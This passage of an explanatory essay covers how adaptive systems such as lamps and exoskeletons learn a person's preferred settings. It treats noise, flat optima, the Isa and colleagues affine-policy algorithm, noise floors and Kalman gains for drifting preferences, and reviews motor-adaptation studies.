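| 100 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.0 |

With H = 0.75, it takes 10,000 settings to match the precision of 100 independent ones. The correlation between immediate neighbors is only 0.41, so a designer who checked only neighboring settings would think this case milder than the one with a correlation of 0.8, although in the long run it is much worse. *Confidence intervals for time averages in the presence of long‐range correlations* (2016), which studies the Earth's surface temperature, also notes that data with long-range correlations can require much larger samples.

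An exoskeleton can record 10,000 strides in less than five hours of walking, whereas someone who adjusts a lamp twice a week would need almost a century to make as many adjustments. Correlation slows learning, but the error shrinks toward zero as long as H is below 1 and theta stays fixed.

### When the optimum is flat

A person's settings cluster around theta only if the person notices when the slider is away from it. Suppose they stop adjusting once the loss, ½k(x − theta)², falls to a threshold c below which they can't feel it. Every position within √(2c/k) of theta then feels equally good. With k = 0.02 and c = 0.25, this zone extends 5 points on either side of theta. If the loss curve is 25 times flatter, with k = 0.0008, the zone extends 25 points, and a person whose theta is 60 will accept anything from 35 to 85.

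Their settings now give much less information about where theta is, but the system's mistakes also cause smaller losses. A miss of 10 points causes a loss of 1 unit on the steep curve and 0.04 on the flat one. On both curves, the excess loss is at most 0.25 anywhere inside the zone.

The two effects can cancel exactly. If the person is equally likely to stop anywhere in the zone, the variance of the settings is 2c/3k, so the flat curve produces 25 times as much variance as the steep one. Estimating theta to within a given distance then takes 25 times as many settings. But the expected excess cost of using the average of n settings is c/3n for both curves. A designer who wants to keep that cost below a given level therefore needs the same number of settings for either curve.

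In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a different problem, in which a controller must learn from data how a machine behaves. Their lower limit on the excess cost combines the curvature of the cost with the inverse of the Fisher information. If the data contain little information about a quantity, the limit rises substantially only when the cost is sensitive to that quantity.

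However, the location of a cost function's optimum does not show how flat the function is around it. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) gives the example of two cost functions, a² and a⁴, which are both lowest when the action a is zero. People who minimized either one perfectly would act identically, but an action of 0.1 has a cost of 0.01 under the first and only 0.0001 under the second.

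People may also not stop at random within the zone. Someone who always raises the brightness from zero and stops as soon as it feels right will end up near 35 every time, so the average settles at the lower edge of the zone, 25 points from theta. This error is systematic, though the person can barely feel it.

Researchers tuning assistive devices have found ranges of settings over which the cost barely changes. In *The Use of Implicit Human Motor Behaviour in the Online Personalisation*, Garcia-Rosas, Yu and colleagues (2020) fitted three able-bodied people with an additional, artificial elbow whose speed was proportional to the shoulder's. They varied the ratio of elbow speed to shoulder speed from 0.8 to 2.7 and calculated a cost from how far the trunk and shoulder moved forward to compensate during a reach. Fitted parabolas put the three people's optimal ratios at 1.99, 1.90 and 1.92,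 but in the data the cost was lowest across a range of ratios. When an algorithm later tuned the elbow for the same people, it settled within that range.

Garcia-Rosas and colleagues suggest two explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Within the flat range, the extra movement may have been no larger than each person's natural variation, in which case any value in that range would suit them. Or the sensors, which recorded only the trunk and shoulder, may have missed a burden that the person felt. In that case the designer's measure would be flat but the person's objective would not, and a wrong value might matter a good deal to the person.

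A newer experiment found a similar pattern in energy use. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton until they were satisfied. Their choices differed by up to 22.5 percent of a stride, and the assistance they chose reduced the energy used in walking by an average of 16.6 percent compared with wearing the device without assistance. The researchers then shifted one timing at a time by 4 or 8 percent of a stride in each direction and found no significant effect on energy use for any of the four.

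This is weaker evidence of a flat optimum than it may seem, because the sample was small, energy measurements are noisy, and earlier studies found that energy use rises on both sides of the best timing. Shifting several timings together might also have had a larger effect. Some participants explored only one side of the starting value for a timing, like the person who always raises the brightness from zero. Since everyone started from the same values, this could have biased the results, although Schäfer and colleagues consider the effect negligible because the final choices varied so much.

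In *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?*, Medrano, Thomas and Rouse (2022) measured how much energy use must change before people notice. Ten people walked in ankle exoskeletons that changed their assistance every two minutes. After each change, the participants signaled with a thumb up or down whether they were exerting themselves more than before. On average, energy use had to change by 22.7 percent for people to judge the direction correctly three times out of four. Individual thresholds ranged from 6.4 to 69.9 percent.

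Exoskeletons in earlier studies had reduced energy use by about 9.6 percent on average. According to Medrano and colleagues' fitted curve, an average user would judge a change of that size correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Only three of the ten participants had thresholds below 9.6 percent. A system that relied on wearers to report when walking became easier would therefore get little information from most of them about improvements of that size.

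A mistake that people can't feel can still matter to them in other ways. Someone who has to walk all day may want to save 9.6 percent of their energy even if they wouldn't notice the difference within two minutes. Medrano and colleagues also point out that savings may become easier to perceive over longer use.

Movement may reveal more than conscious judgment. In earlier experiments that Medrano and colleagues cite, people changed how they walked to save around 5 percent of their energy, far less than they could notice. It is unclear whether their bodies were responding to energy use itself or to something that varies with it. Either way, the finding supports learning from how people move, as Slade and colleagues did, as well as from what they report.

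People can also be precise in their judgments about things that have little effect on energy use. The wearers in Ingraham and colleagues' study repeated their preferred timing to within about 1.5 percent of the gait cycle, whereas Schäfer and colleagues found no significant change in energy use for shifts of 8 percent. The devices assisted different joints, so the figures are not directly comparable. But comfort or stability could easily have a sharp optimum even where energy use barely changes, and a designer who measured only energy use would then conclude that the wearer's choice hardly mattered.

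### The cost of the person's own errors

More data can reduce the error in the system's estimate, but when the person still does part of the task, their own errors also make the result worse. This loss, the *execution cost*, averages 1 unit for a person who sets the slider by hand. The average is the same for the thousandth setting as for the first, whether or not the system knows theta.

Suppose a room has two lamps with the same theta and the same loss curve. The person sets one, and the system sets the other to the average of the person's n earlier settings. The expected total excess loss is 1 + 1/n units, which is 2 after one setting, 1.04 after 25 and 1.01 after 100. It can never fall below 1 because the person's own settings vary. The system's own error halves between 25 and 100 settings, but the total falls by only 0.03 units, so looking only at the total could make it seem that the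 system had almost stopped learning after 25.

Lee and colleagues avoid this confusion by comparing each controller's cost with that of the best possible controller for the same machine, rather than with zero. Random disturbances make even the best controller incur some cost. Subtracting that cost leaves only the part that comes from not knowing enough.

The design of the system can reduce the execution cost, which data alone cannot do. *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* (2024) uses recorded movements to estimate both a person's cost function and the size of their noise. Its controller uses both estimates when it shares a movement with the person. The designer can set the controller either to preserve the variability the person's position would have without help or to reduce it.

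The system could reduce the variability by setting the lamp's brightness halfway between the person's new slider setting and its own estimate of the brightness they want. With an estimate based on 100 earlier settings, this would cut the person's average excess loss from 1 unit to about 0.25. But if the person changed their mind and moved the slider by 20 points, the brightness would at first change by only 10.

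## Can a system reach a person's optimum without ever seeing the objective?

A system that averages enough brightness settings can learn how bright a person wants a lamp to be. But suppose the system also controls the light's warmth, which the person can't adjust. If they want the same brightness at any warmth, their brightness settings contain no information about the warmth they prefer, however many the system collects. Lazarski (2026), in *One Step to Alignment*, proves a hard bound on what a robot can infer as a passive observer, no matter how rational the human is.

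Lazarski gets past this bound by having the human act as a teacher. In January 2025, Isa and colleagues published an algorithm that requires no teaching. The system makes its own action depend on the person's, varies that dependence, and observes how the person responds.

### One round of the algorithm

The system keeps an estimate ĥ of the person's best action and an estimate m̂ of its own. In each trial it follows the rule

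m = L · (h − ĥ) + m̂,

where h is the person's action and m is the system's. This is an *affine policy*, meaning that a plot of m against h is a straight line. L is its slope, and the line always passes through the system's current estimates.

A round has two trials. In the flat trial the slope L is zero, so the system holds m at m̂ while the person settles on an action. The average of that action becomes the new ĥ. In the sloped trial L is 1, so m moves one unit for each unit h moves, which gives the person indirect control of m. If m is badly placed, they can improve it by moving h, but only by taking h away from its own best position. They settle where the total cost is lowest. The system then changes m̂ by a fraction α (the *adaptation gain*) of the difference between the resulting m and m̂.

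The cost from the earlier example, ½h² + ½m², is lowest when both actions are zero. Suppose the system starts with ĥ = 0.2 and m̂ = 0.6. In the flat trial, the person's best response is h = 0, which corrects ĥ at once. The sloped trial still uses the old estimates, so its rule is m = h + 0.4. The person's cost is then ½h² + ½(h + 0.4)², which is lowest at h = −0.2, where m is 0.2. With α = 1, the system adopts 0.2 as its new m̂. The next two rounds bring m̂ to 0.1 and then 0.05. The cost at the system's estimates falls from 0.2 to 0.02, then to 0.005 and 0.00125.

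The system never works out the cost function. If every cost in the game doubled, the person would respond in exactly the same way, and the system would reach the same point without learning that each mistake now had twice the cost.

However, the speed depends on how the cost function weights the two actions. If it weights a deviation in h nine times as heavily as an equal deviation in m, the person will hardly move h to correct m. The system then removes a tenth of its remaining error in each round instead of half, and needs about 22 rounds to reduce the error tenfold instead of about three. The circle game weights the two deviations equally, so it is a fairly easy case.

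### The circle experiments

Isa and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and told them to "keep this circle as small as possible". The circle's radius showed the current cost. Participants controlled h with a computer mouse while the algorithm controlled m. The system used the average of both actions over the last five seconds of each trial, by which time most people should have settled.

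To stop participants from memorizing the answer, the experimenters placed the best position an eighth of the screen's width from the center and randomly mirrored the mouse's movement in some trials. In the simplest game, the system's first estimate was one of eight equally spaced points on a circle of radius 0.65 around the optimum, with ten people assigned to each point. In the larger games, they drew the first estimate at random from within that distance of the optimum. Every game lasted ten rounds, with α = 1.

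| Actions controlled by the person | Actions controlled by the system | Participants | Trials per round | Length of a trial | Total playing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80 | 2 | 10 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 3 | 25 seconds | 12 minutes 30 seconds |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 5 | 25 seconds | 20 minutes 50 seconds |

The larger games need more trials because the system has to test each link between one of the person's actions and one of its own. Trials were longer when people controlled two actions because participants found that task harder.

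In the one-by-one game, the system's median estimates moved quickly to the optimum from all eight starting points, and the cost fell toward zero. Their path closely matched a simulation in which the person always gives the exact best response. The estimates also converged in the three larger games.

A median can be close to the optimum even if the system serves many individuals badly. If half the participants end up with an m̂ of 0.1 and half with −0.1, the median is optimal although nobody has a perfect system. We can also learn little about the effect of noise from the match with the simulation, because random errors that are equally likely in both directions don't shift the median. Isa and colleagues show how errors varied between people in box plots spanning the 5th to 95th percentiles, but do not give the final medians or percentiles as numbers.

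In theory, less than 0.1% of the starting error remains after ten rounds of the one-by-one game. Any larger error must come from the participants' variability or from a departure from the best response, so more rounds with the same settings would not have removed it.

The participants may also have been less variable than the general population. Before, during and after the game, they had to pass a test by bringing the cursor close enough to the best position, and anyone who failed five times in a row could not continue. The test sensibly excludes people who aren't trying, but it could also exclude people who are trying and can't do it, and an exoskeleton or a lamp has to work for them too.

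The random mirroring may also have helped the algorithm. Someone who always stops slightly too far to the right errs in one direction in normal trials and in the other in mirrored ones. Mirroring thus turns a systematic error into a random one, which tends to cancel out over many trials. Without mirroring, the algorithm passes the bias on in full. If someone sets h 5 points too low in every trial, both ĥ and m̂ end up 5 points too low, whatever the adaptation gain.

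The main limitation, as Isa and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experimenters prescribed the objective. This let them check whether the system had found the right answer, but it also meant that participants knew exactly what to minimize and could see the cost change as they moved. Exoskeleton wearers have no such display, and in the experiment by Medrano and colleagues they were poor at judging changes in their own energy use. Isa and colleagues propose a test in assisted walking, where researchers could compare their algorithm with methods that measure energy use directly. They note that for most other human-robot tasks the person's cost is unknown, so the algorithm could run but would have no baseline for comparison.

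The algorithm also depends on people giving their best response to the system's policy. Isa and colleagues had earlier found that people quickly do this in repeated games, including those in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines* (2023), where the person and the machine had different objectives.

### The general theorem

The 2025 results show that the algorithm can work but leave the conditions that guarantee convergence to future work. The 2026 paper by Isa, Burden and Ratliff gives such conditions for a more general algorithm, and Isa's poster describes its steps.

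The helper (the system) now works in rounds called epochs. At the start of each epoch, it picks a slope from a fixed set, multiplies it by a number called the response gain, and commits to the resulting policy. The other agent, a person or a program, then has a fixed number of steps to reduce its cost under that policy. It can use any suitable method, including the best response and common machine-learning algorithms. The pair of actions it reaches becomes the starting point for the next epoch.

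This works because each policy limits the two agents to pairs of actions on a straight line through the pair they reached last time. If the person finds the lowest-cost pair on the line, the cost cannot be higher than before, because the previous pair was still available. The person does the minimizing, so the system never needs to see the cost and only has to choose lines that contain a lower-cost pair.

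The objective and the lines must satisfy three conditions for the cost to keep falling at a steady rate. First, the objective must be smooth, meaning its slope does not change abruptly. If the cost surface has a sharp crease, the person can get stuck on it at the lowest point of the current line, even though other directions lead lower.

The objective must also satisfy the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition*:

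(slope)² ≥ 2μ · (excess cost),

for some positive number μ. (When there are several actions, "slope" means the length of the gradient, which is the slope in the steepest direction.) The condition says that the cost surface must be steep wherever there is much left to gain. *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient for Log-Growth Control* (2026) describes it as a condition under which methods that follow the slope converge linearly, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step.

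The slider's quadratic cost satisfies the condition. At a distance of 10 points from theta, the slope is 0.2 and the excess cost is 1 unit. The squared slope, 0.04, equals 2 × 0.02 × 1, so μ equals the curvature, 0.02.

The condition fails for a person who likes a lamp best at 80 but likes 20 almost as much. The slope at 20 is zero because any small change makes things worse, yet 80 would still be better. A system that only sees the person make local improvements could settle at 20 permanently. The cost a⁴ from the previous section also fails the condition, because near its minimum the slope vanishes too quickly compared with the excess cost. So the theorem covers many objectives that are not simple bowls, but not those with several separate dips or an extremely flat bottom.

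Isa's third condition, "subspace alignment", concerns the directions of the lines. The system's set of slopes has to let the person reduce every kind of remaining error. The one-by-one game shows why some such condition is necessary. If the system used only flat policies, the person could bring h to zero but could never change m, so the cost would stop falling after one epoch.

Under these conditions, the earlier bound holds, so after k epochs the expected excess cost is at most ρᵏ times its starting value, plus the noise floor ε. The bound is on the expected cost partly because the helper picks its slopes at random. If the agent optimizes without noise, the ε term disappears, and with ρ = 0.5, ten epochs reduce the expected excess cost about a thousandfold.

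This upper bound guarantees that the average excess cost will eventually be no more than slightly above ε. It doesn't show that the cost has to stay that high, or what a different algorithm could achieve with the same observations.

The 2026 paper reports convergence in human experiments and in a simulated task where two agents, one trained by reinforcement learning, balance a pole on a moving cart. The cart-pole result suggests the method does not depend on some peculiarity of human behavior, but it cannot show how large the noise floor is for people.

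A system that sees only actions can face other limits besides noise. In the assistance games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the human also observes a hidden state of the world that changes each round, and the two agents must coordinate their responses to it. Their algorithms bring average reward toward at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint strategy would earn. They also prove that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable, even if the human never makes a random error. The circle game avoids this limit because its optimum is a single fixed point and the cost surface slopes down to it from every starting point.

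### How high is the noise floor?

Isa's poster does not give a formula for ε, but the floor for the one-by-one game follows from the 2025 equations. The calculation below, which is not from Isa and colleagues, assumes that the flat trial has a slope of 0 and the sloped trial a slope of 1, as in their experiment. It also assumes that the person's average action in each trial equals the best response plus an independent random error with mean zero and variance s².

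In the flat trial the best response is zero, so ĥ is simply that trial's random error. In the sloped trial, the system's action ends up at (m̂ − ĥ)/2 plus a new random error e. Moving m̂ by a fraction α of the discrepancy therefore gives

new m̂ = (1 − α/2) · m̂ − (α/2) · ĥ + α · e.

The first term is the system's old error, which shrinks by the factor 1 − α/2 in each round. The other two terms bring in new noise, with a variance of α²s²/4 from ĥ and α²s² from e. Once the noise coming in balances the shrinkage, the variance V of m̂ no longer changes:

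V = (1 − α/2)² · V + (5/4) · α² · s²,

which gives

V = 5αs² / (4 − α).

With α = 1, as in the experiments, V is 1.67s² and the system's error falls tenfold in about three rounds. With α = 0.2, V is 0.26s², but a tenfold reduction takes about 22 rounds. A designer who uses a fixed gain has to give up speed for precision.

The calculation may overstate the noise in the sloped trial. The total cost rises twice as steeply there as in the flat trial when h moves away from the best response, so the person may notice smaller errors and settle more precisely.

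Suppose the person controls the lamp's brightness and the system controls its warmth, both from 0 to 100 and each with a curvature of 0.02. In sloped trials, every point of brightness the person adds also adds a point of warmth. If the person's average action in a trial has a standard deviation of 10 points, the warmth estimate ends up with a standard deviation of 12.9 points when α is 1 and 5.1 when α is 0.2. The corresponding average excess costs are 1.67 and 0.26 units.

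A gain that shrinks over time can avoid this choice between speed and precision. Each round in effect gives the system one noisy reading of the best warmth, with a variance of 5s², and the system moves m̂ a fraction α/2 of the way toward it. If α is 2/n in round n, m̂ becomes the average of all the readings so far, and its variance is 5s²/n, which falls toward zero as the rounds continue.

The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in warmth for a system that starts 40 points away from the optimum and already has one noisy reading of the best brightness.

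| Rounds | α = 1 | α = 0.2 | α = 2 divided by the round number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.9 points | 36.1 points | 22.4 points |
| 5 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 12.9 | 5.1 | 2.2 |

After ten rounds, the length of the circle experiments, the system with the high fixed gain is still more accurate than the one with the low fixed gain. The low-gain system becomes the more accurate of the two in the twelfth round. The system with the shrinking gain is more accurate than both throughout, but it works only if the person's optimum doesn't move, because it can hardly respond to a change once its gain is near zero.

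So for a fixed objective and independent, unbiased errors, the floor in this game comes from the system's fixed gain. The person's variability determines how long it takes to reach a given precision. To estimate the best warmth with a standard error of 1 point, the system needs 500 rounds, or 1,000 trials. It could estimate the best brightness equally well from 100 flat trials, so learning about an action that the person controls only indirectly takes ten times as many trials here.

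### The estimate that never improves

By contrast, the algorithm overwrites ĥ, its estimate of the person's own action, with the latest action on each flat trial. The variance of ĥ therefore stays at s² for any value of α.

In the lamp example, the system's brightness estimate would always have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the system had to set both brightness and warmth while the person was away, the brightness error alone would add an average of 1 unit of excess cost. Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 would reduce the total excess cost from 2.67 to 1.26 units, but no choice of α could bring it below 1.

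The system could remedy this by moving ĥ by only a fifth of each new discrepancy while keeping α at 0.2. The standard deviation would then be 3.3 points for brightness and 5.0 points for warmth, and the total excess cost would be 0.36 units. But an error in the system's first guess about brightness would take several rounds to fade, whereas overwriting removes it at once.

Overwriting does less harm when the person still controls their action. In a flat trial, the system's action does not depend on ĥ, so a poor estimate adds nothing to the person's execution cost.

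The same gain α makes the system more aggressive in the two larger games in which people controlled two actions, because there the system adds up the discrepancies from two sloped trials for each of its own actions. With α = 1, this removes all of the old error in m̂ in one round instead of half, but it raises the steady variance from 1.67s² to 2.5s².

### Response gain and epoch length

Isa's general algorithm lets the designer trade speed against noise through the response gain. A version of the one-by-one game shows how large the effects are. Suppose that in each epoch the helper flips a coin to choose a slope of 1 or −1, and multiplies it by a response gain ν. The person gives the best response plus a random error of variance s², and the next epoch starts from the resulting pair of actions. For the cost ½h² + ½m², the average excess cost then settles at exactly (1 + ν²)s², and on the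 way there the part above that level shrinks by the factor (1 + ν⁴)/(1 + ν²)² per epoch. (These formulas, too, are a calculation from the published rules and not Isa's.)

| Response gain | Factor per epoch | Epochs for a tenfold reduction in excess cost, without noise | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 30 | 1.04s² |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 6 | 1.25s² |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 2s² |
| 2 | 0.68 | 6 | 5s² |

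Lowering the response gain from 1 to 0.5 slows learning and reduces the floor by more than a third. Lowering it further to 0.2 makes learning another five times slower, and the floor hardly changes. The floor cannot fall below s² in this version, because each epoch starts from a single noisy pair of actions and ignores the earlier ones. Raising the response gain above 1 has no advantage and increases the noise, because any error in the person's action moves the system's action by ν times as much.

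The other setting is the epoch length, the number of steps in which the person or program can adapt before the helper changes its policy. According to Isa's poster, longer epochs bring the agent closer to the best response and so speed up convergence, but can add more noise per epoch.

That is what we would expect from a program that improves in small, noisy steps, although more time usually makes people more accurate. Suppose each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the best response and adds a random error with a variance of 1. After one step, 80 percent of the distance remains and the accumulated noise has a variance of 1. After five steps, 33 percent remains and the variance is 2.5. After 20 steps, only 1 percent remains and the variance has leveled off at about 2.8. Longer epochs barely change either figure.

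For people, the effect depends on how the system measures their action. Isa and colleagues recorded 60 samples per second and averaged the last five seconds of each trial, or 300 samples. A longer recording would smooth out more of the hand's jitter. But if someone misjudges the best position at the start of a trial and stays there, every sample contains the same error. If such misjudgments account for half of the lamp user's variance of 100, even an endless trial would only reduce the standard deviation from 10 points to 7.1. It would be better to use the time for more trials, as long as the person makes a new judgment in each one.

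## How fast should a system adapt when the objective can change?

If a person's objective never changes, a system can reduce its gain over time and learn the optimum more and more precisely. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951), Robbins and Monro gave two conditions on how fast the gain may shrink. The gains must add up to infinity, so that the system can cover any distance from its first guess, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of noise dies away. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions, and on the slider they produce the plain average of the settings. Gains that halve each time, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, shrink too fast. If the first guess were 40 points off, 11.6 points of that error would, on average, remain forever.

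Now suppose the person's taste in lighting slowly changes. Between one setting and the next, theta moves up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. After 100 settings, which is about a year for someone who adjusts the lamp twice a week, theta is typically 10 points from where it started. The plain average now improves for a while and then gets worse, because it gives a setting from years ago as much weight as yesterday's. If we ignore the ends of the scale, its typical error is 3.3 points after 17 settings, 5.8 after 100 and 18 after 1,000.

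### The error at a constant gain

With a constant gain g, each new setting multiplies the weight of every earlier one by 1 − g, so old settings gradually lose influence.

Let V be the variance of the system's error just after an update. Before the next setting theta moves, which raises the variance to V + q, where q is the variance of the drift per setting (here 1). The system then keeps a fraction 1 − g of its old error and takes in a fraction g of the new setting's random error, which has variance r (here 100). In the long run the variance stops changing:

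V = (1 − g)² · (V + q) + g² · r,

which gives

V = [(1 − g)² · q + g² · r] / [g(2 − g)].

| Gain | Variance from noise | Variance from drift | Typical error | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 49.2 | 7.1 points | 0.50 units |
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.095 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 0.3 | 5.8 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

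Nearly all of the error comes from following noise when the gain is 0.5, and from falling behind theta as it drifts when the gain is 0.01. If theta were fixed, the drift column would be zero.

### The Kalman gain

Just before a new setting arrives, the system has an estimate whose error has variance V + q. The new setting has an error with variance r. The most precise way to combine two independent, unbiased measurements is to weight each in inverse proportion to its variance, so the best gain is

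g = (V + q) / (V + q + r).

This is the *Kalman gain*, after the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who published the method in 1960. Combining it with the formula for V gives the smallest error variance that the system can maintain:

V = [√(q² + 4qr) − q] / 2.

For the slider, V is 9.5, the typical error is 3.1 points and the gain is 0.095. The system therefore attributes about a tenth of each discrepancy to error in its own estimate and the rest to noise in the setting.

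When drift is slow compared with the noise, V is roughly √(qr), which is 10 here. If the drift and the errors both follow bell curves, no other rule using the same settings has a smaller average squared error. So this floor is a strict limit, unlike the one in the circle game, which came from the rule. The limit requires both noise and drift, because without drift the system could average the noise away, and without noise it could copy the latest setting.

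Waiting longer would not reduce the system's error, which would still be 3.1 points after a million more settings. More frequent settings would reduce it, but slowly. If the person set the slider 16 times as often, while their taste drifted no faster and their errors stayed independent, the system's error would halve to about 1.6 points.

A preference that moves steadily in one direction is harder to follow than one that wanders. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, allow any pattern of movement whose average squared step stays below a limit. Their bound on the squared error has one part proportional to the gain and another inversely proportional to its square, so no gain makes the sum arbitrarily small. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) derives a similar bound, in which the best gain is higher when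 the target moves more and lower when there is more noise.

If theta rises by exactly 1 point per setting, the best constant gain is about 0.28 and the typical error is 4.8 points. About 2.6 points of this is lag, a systematic error that keeps the estimate behind theta. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds the same kind of lag in a model where people and an AI both adapt to steadily changing social conditions. In that model, the lasting gap between the person's values and the AI's equals the speed of the change divided by the AI's learning rate.

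A system could reduce the lag by estimating the speed of the drift and extrapolating, but it would overshoot when the drift stopped. *Operational Regimes in Non-Convex Optimization* (2026) analyzes a system that averages only the most recent observations of a target that can move by a limited amount per step. With the best window length, the error grows as the cube root of the drift rate, and no method can improve on that scaling if the system knows only the drift's maximum speed.

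### How people correct their own movements

People face the same problem when they miss a target. They should correct the whole error if they aimed badly, but none of it if they aimed well and muscle noise caused the miss. But as van Beers points out, the brain observes only the miss, which infinitely many combinations of bad aim and noise could have produced.

Here the aim corresponds to theta, because planning errors accumulate from one movement to the next, and execution noise corresponds to the random error in a setting. Van Beers estimated the two kinds of noise at q = 21 and r = 79, which gives a Kalman gain of 0.40. In his model, correcting 40 percent of each error also minimizes the variance of the landing points. His eight participants corrected 38 percent on average. Correcting only 10 percent would have raised the variance by nearly half, and correcting 90 percent by a quarter.

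In a further experiment, van Beers secretly exaggerated the displayed errors by half for six of the same people. If they had kept correcting 38 percent of what they saw, they would have overcorrected, and successive errors would have had a correlation of about −0.17. Errors in direction showed this correlation, but errors in distance were nearly uncorrelated. People may have lowered their correction rate to suit the new conditions. Or they may correct a smaller fraction of large errors, which would make the match with the best gain less impressive.

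A stronger test is whether people with different kinds of noise also correct at different rates. In *Individual Differences in Motor Noise and Adaptation Rate Are Optimally Related*, Van der Vliet, Frens and colleagues (2018) had 69 people each make 900 reaching movements of 10 centimeters with a robotic handle. Participants saw a cursor but not their hand. In the first half, the cursor was either accurate or hidden during the movement, which helped to separate planning noise from execution noise. In the second half, the experimenters rotated the cursor's path by an angle that stayed between −9 and 9 degrees and changed by 1.5 degrees every 8 to 12 movements, and they measured how closely people followed these changes.

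People with more planning noise adapted faster (a regression coefficient of 0.44, with a 95 percent interval from 0.27 to 0.59), and people with more execution noise adapted more slowly (−0.39, from −0.50 to −0.30). Together, the two kinds of noise explained about 32 percent of the variation in adaptation rates. The Kalman gain calculated from each person's noise correlated with their actual rate at 0.54. Averaged across the group, the gain and the actual rate differed by only 10 percent.

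The rates were much lower than in van Beers's experiment. One participant corrected 5.5 percent of each error and another 14 percent. But the formula also gives a lower optimal rate for the individual cases that van der Vliet and colleagues describe, because the standard deviation of execution noise in those cases was at least six times that of planning noise, compared with about twice in van Beers's experiment.

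The study set out to explain a contradiction. In 2014, Wu and colleagues reported that people whose movements vary more learn faster, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.45 in two experiments. He, Liang and colleagues (2016) could not confirm this in *The Statistical Determinants of the Speed of Motor Learning*. They ran four experiments with 20 people each, comparing two conditions that differed in how variable people's movements were. In the first experiment, people corrected 7.2 percent of an error in the more variable condition and 11.3 percent in the less variable one. In the second, they corrected 10.0 percent in the more variable condition and 7.1 percent in the less variable one. The last two experiments found no significant difference.

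He and colleagues also reanalyzed five earlier studies with 132 participants in total, and found a correlation of −0.06 between variability and learning rate. They calculated that they would have had a 95 percent chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.17. More recently, *Reinforcement drives within- not between-trial motor adaptation* found a correlation of 0.81 between early variability and learning rate in a curling task. In a reaching task, the correlation was only 0.21 and was not significant.

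Van der Vliet and colleagues' explanation is that total variability combines two kinds of noise with opposite effects. A person can be variable because their aim wanders, which calls for a high gain, or because their execution is noisy, which calls for a low one. Total variability can therefore go with faster learning, slower learning or neither, depending on which kind dominates. Kalman filter simulations by He and colleagues show the same thing.

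There are two reasons to doubt that individuals are tuned this precisely. Van der Vliet and colleagues estimated noise and adaptation rates by fitting one model to the same movements, so errors in the fit could create a relationship between the two estimates. When they removed this possible source, the figure fell from 0.54 to 0.38. *Statistical determinants of visuomotor adaptation along different dimensions during naturalistic 3D reaches* (Ferrea, Franke and colleagues, 2022) found no such relationship between individuals. Its 26 participants reached for targets in virtual reality while the experimenters rotated the cursor's path in one of three planes. The Kalman gain explained why people adapted faster in some planes than in others, but not why one person adapted faster than another in the same plane.

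There is better evidence for the direction of the effect, because experimenters can change the noise themselves. In *Applied Motor Noise Affects Specific Learning Mechanisms during Short-Term Adaptation* (2025), Foray, Zhou and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups that learned to reach while a robot pushed their hand sideways. For two of the groups, the robot also shook the hand ten times a second, with a force of 3 or 7 newtons. More shaking led to slower adaptation. People seem to lower their gain when errors become less informative, though it is uncertain how close each person comes to the best value.

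### Telling a change of mind from a noisy action

An adaptive system has to estimate q and r from the person's actions. Suppose its estimate of theta is 60 and the person sets the slider to 35. With r = 100 and q = 1, settings at least 25 points from the estimate occur about once in 57, or nearly twice a year for the lamp. If the person's preference changes by that much only once every two years, most such settings are errors. The system cannot tell from one action whether the preference has changed, because a large error and a new preference can produce the same setting.

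A long record contains more information because drift builds up over time, while independent errors do not. The squared difference between two settings d steps apart averages 2r + dq, which in the example is 201 for neighboring settings and 300 for settings 100 steps apart. We can find r from the average at short distances and q from how fast the average grows with distance.

Estimating q this way takes a lot of data. Suppose the system compares the average of the lamp's first 50 settings with the average of the next 50, and accepts a 5 percent risk of finding drift where there is none. After a year of settings, it would detect the drift in the example only about half the time. However, a rough estimate of q is enough. If the estimate is off by a factor of four in either direction, the system's gain is off by about a factor of two, and its typical error rises only from 3.1 to 3.5 points.

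The system can also check its gain by measuring the correlation between successive differences, where each difference is between a new setting and the system's previous estimate. With a gain of 0.01, the correlation is 0.33, because the estimate stays on the same side of theta for a long time. With a gain of 0.5, it is −0.24, because the estimate moves too far after each error and the next setting tends to fall on the other side. At the Kalman gain, the correlation is zero. Van Beers similarly interprets the near-zero correlation between people's successive errors as a sign that their correction rate is close to optimal.

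Both methods assume that the person's errors are independent. If the errors wander instead, they look like a drifting preference, and the system sets its gain too high. In principle, a long enough record can separate the two, because wandering errors usually stay within some range, whereas a drifting preference may not. But a preference that also stays within a range would leave the same record.

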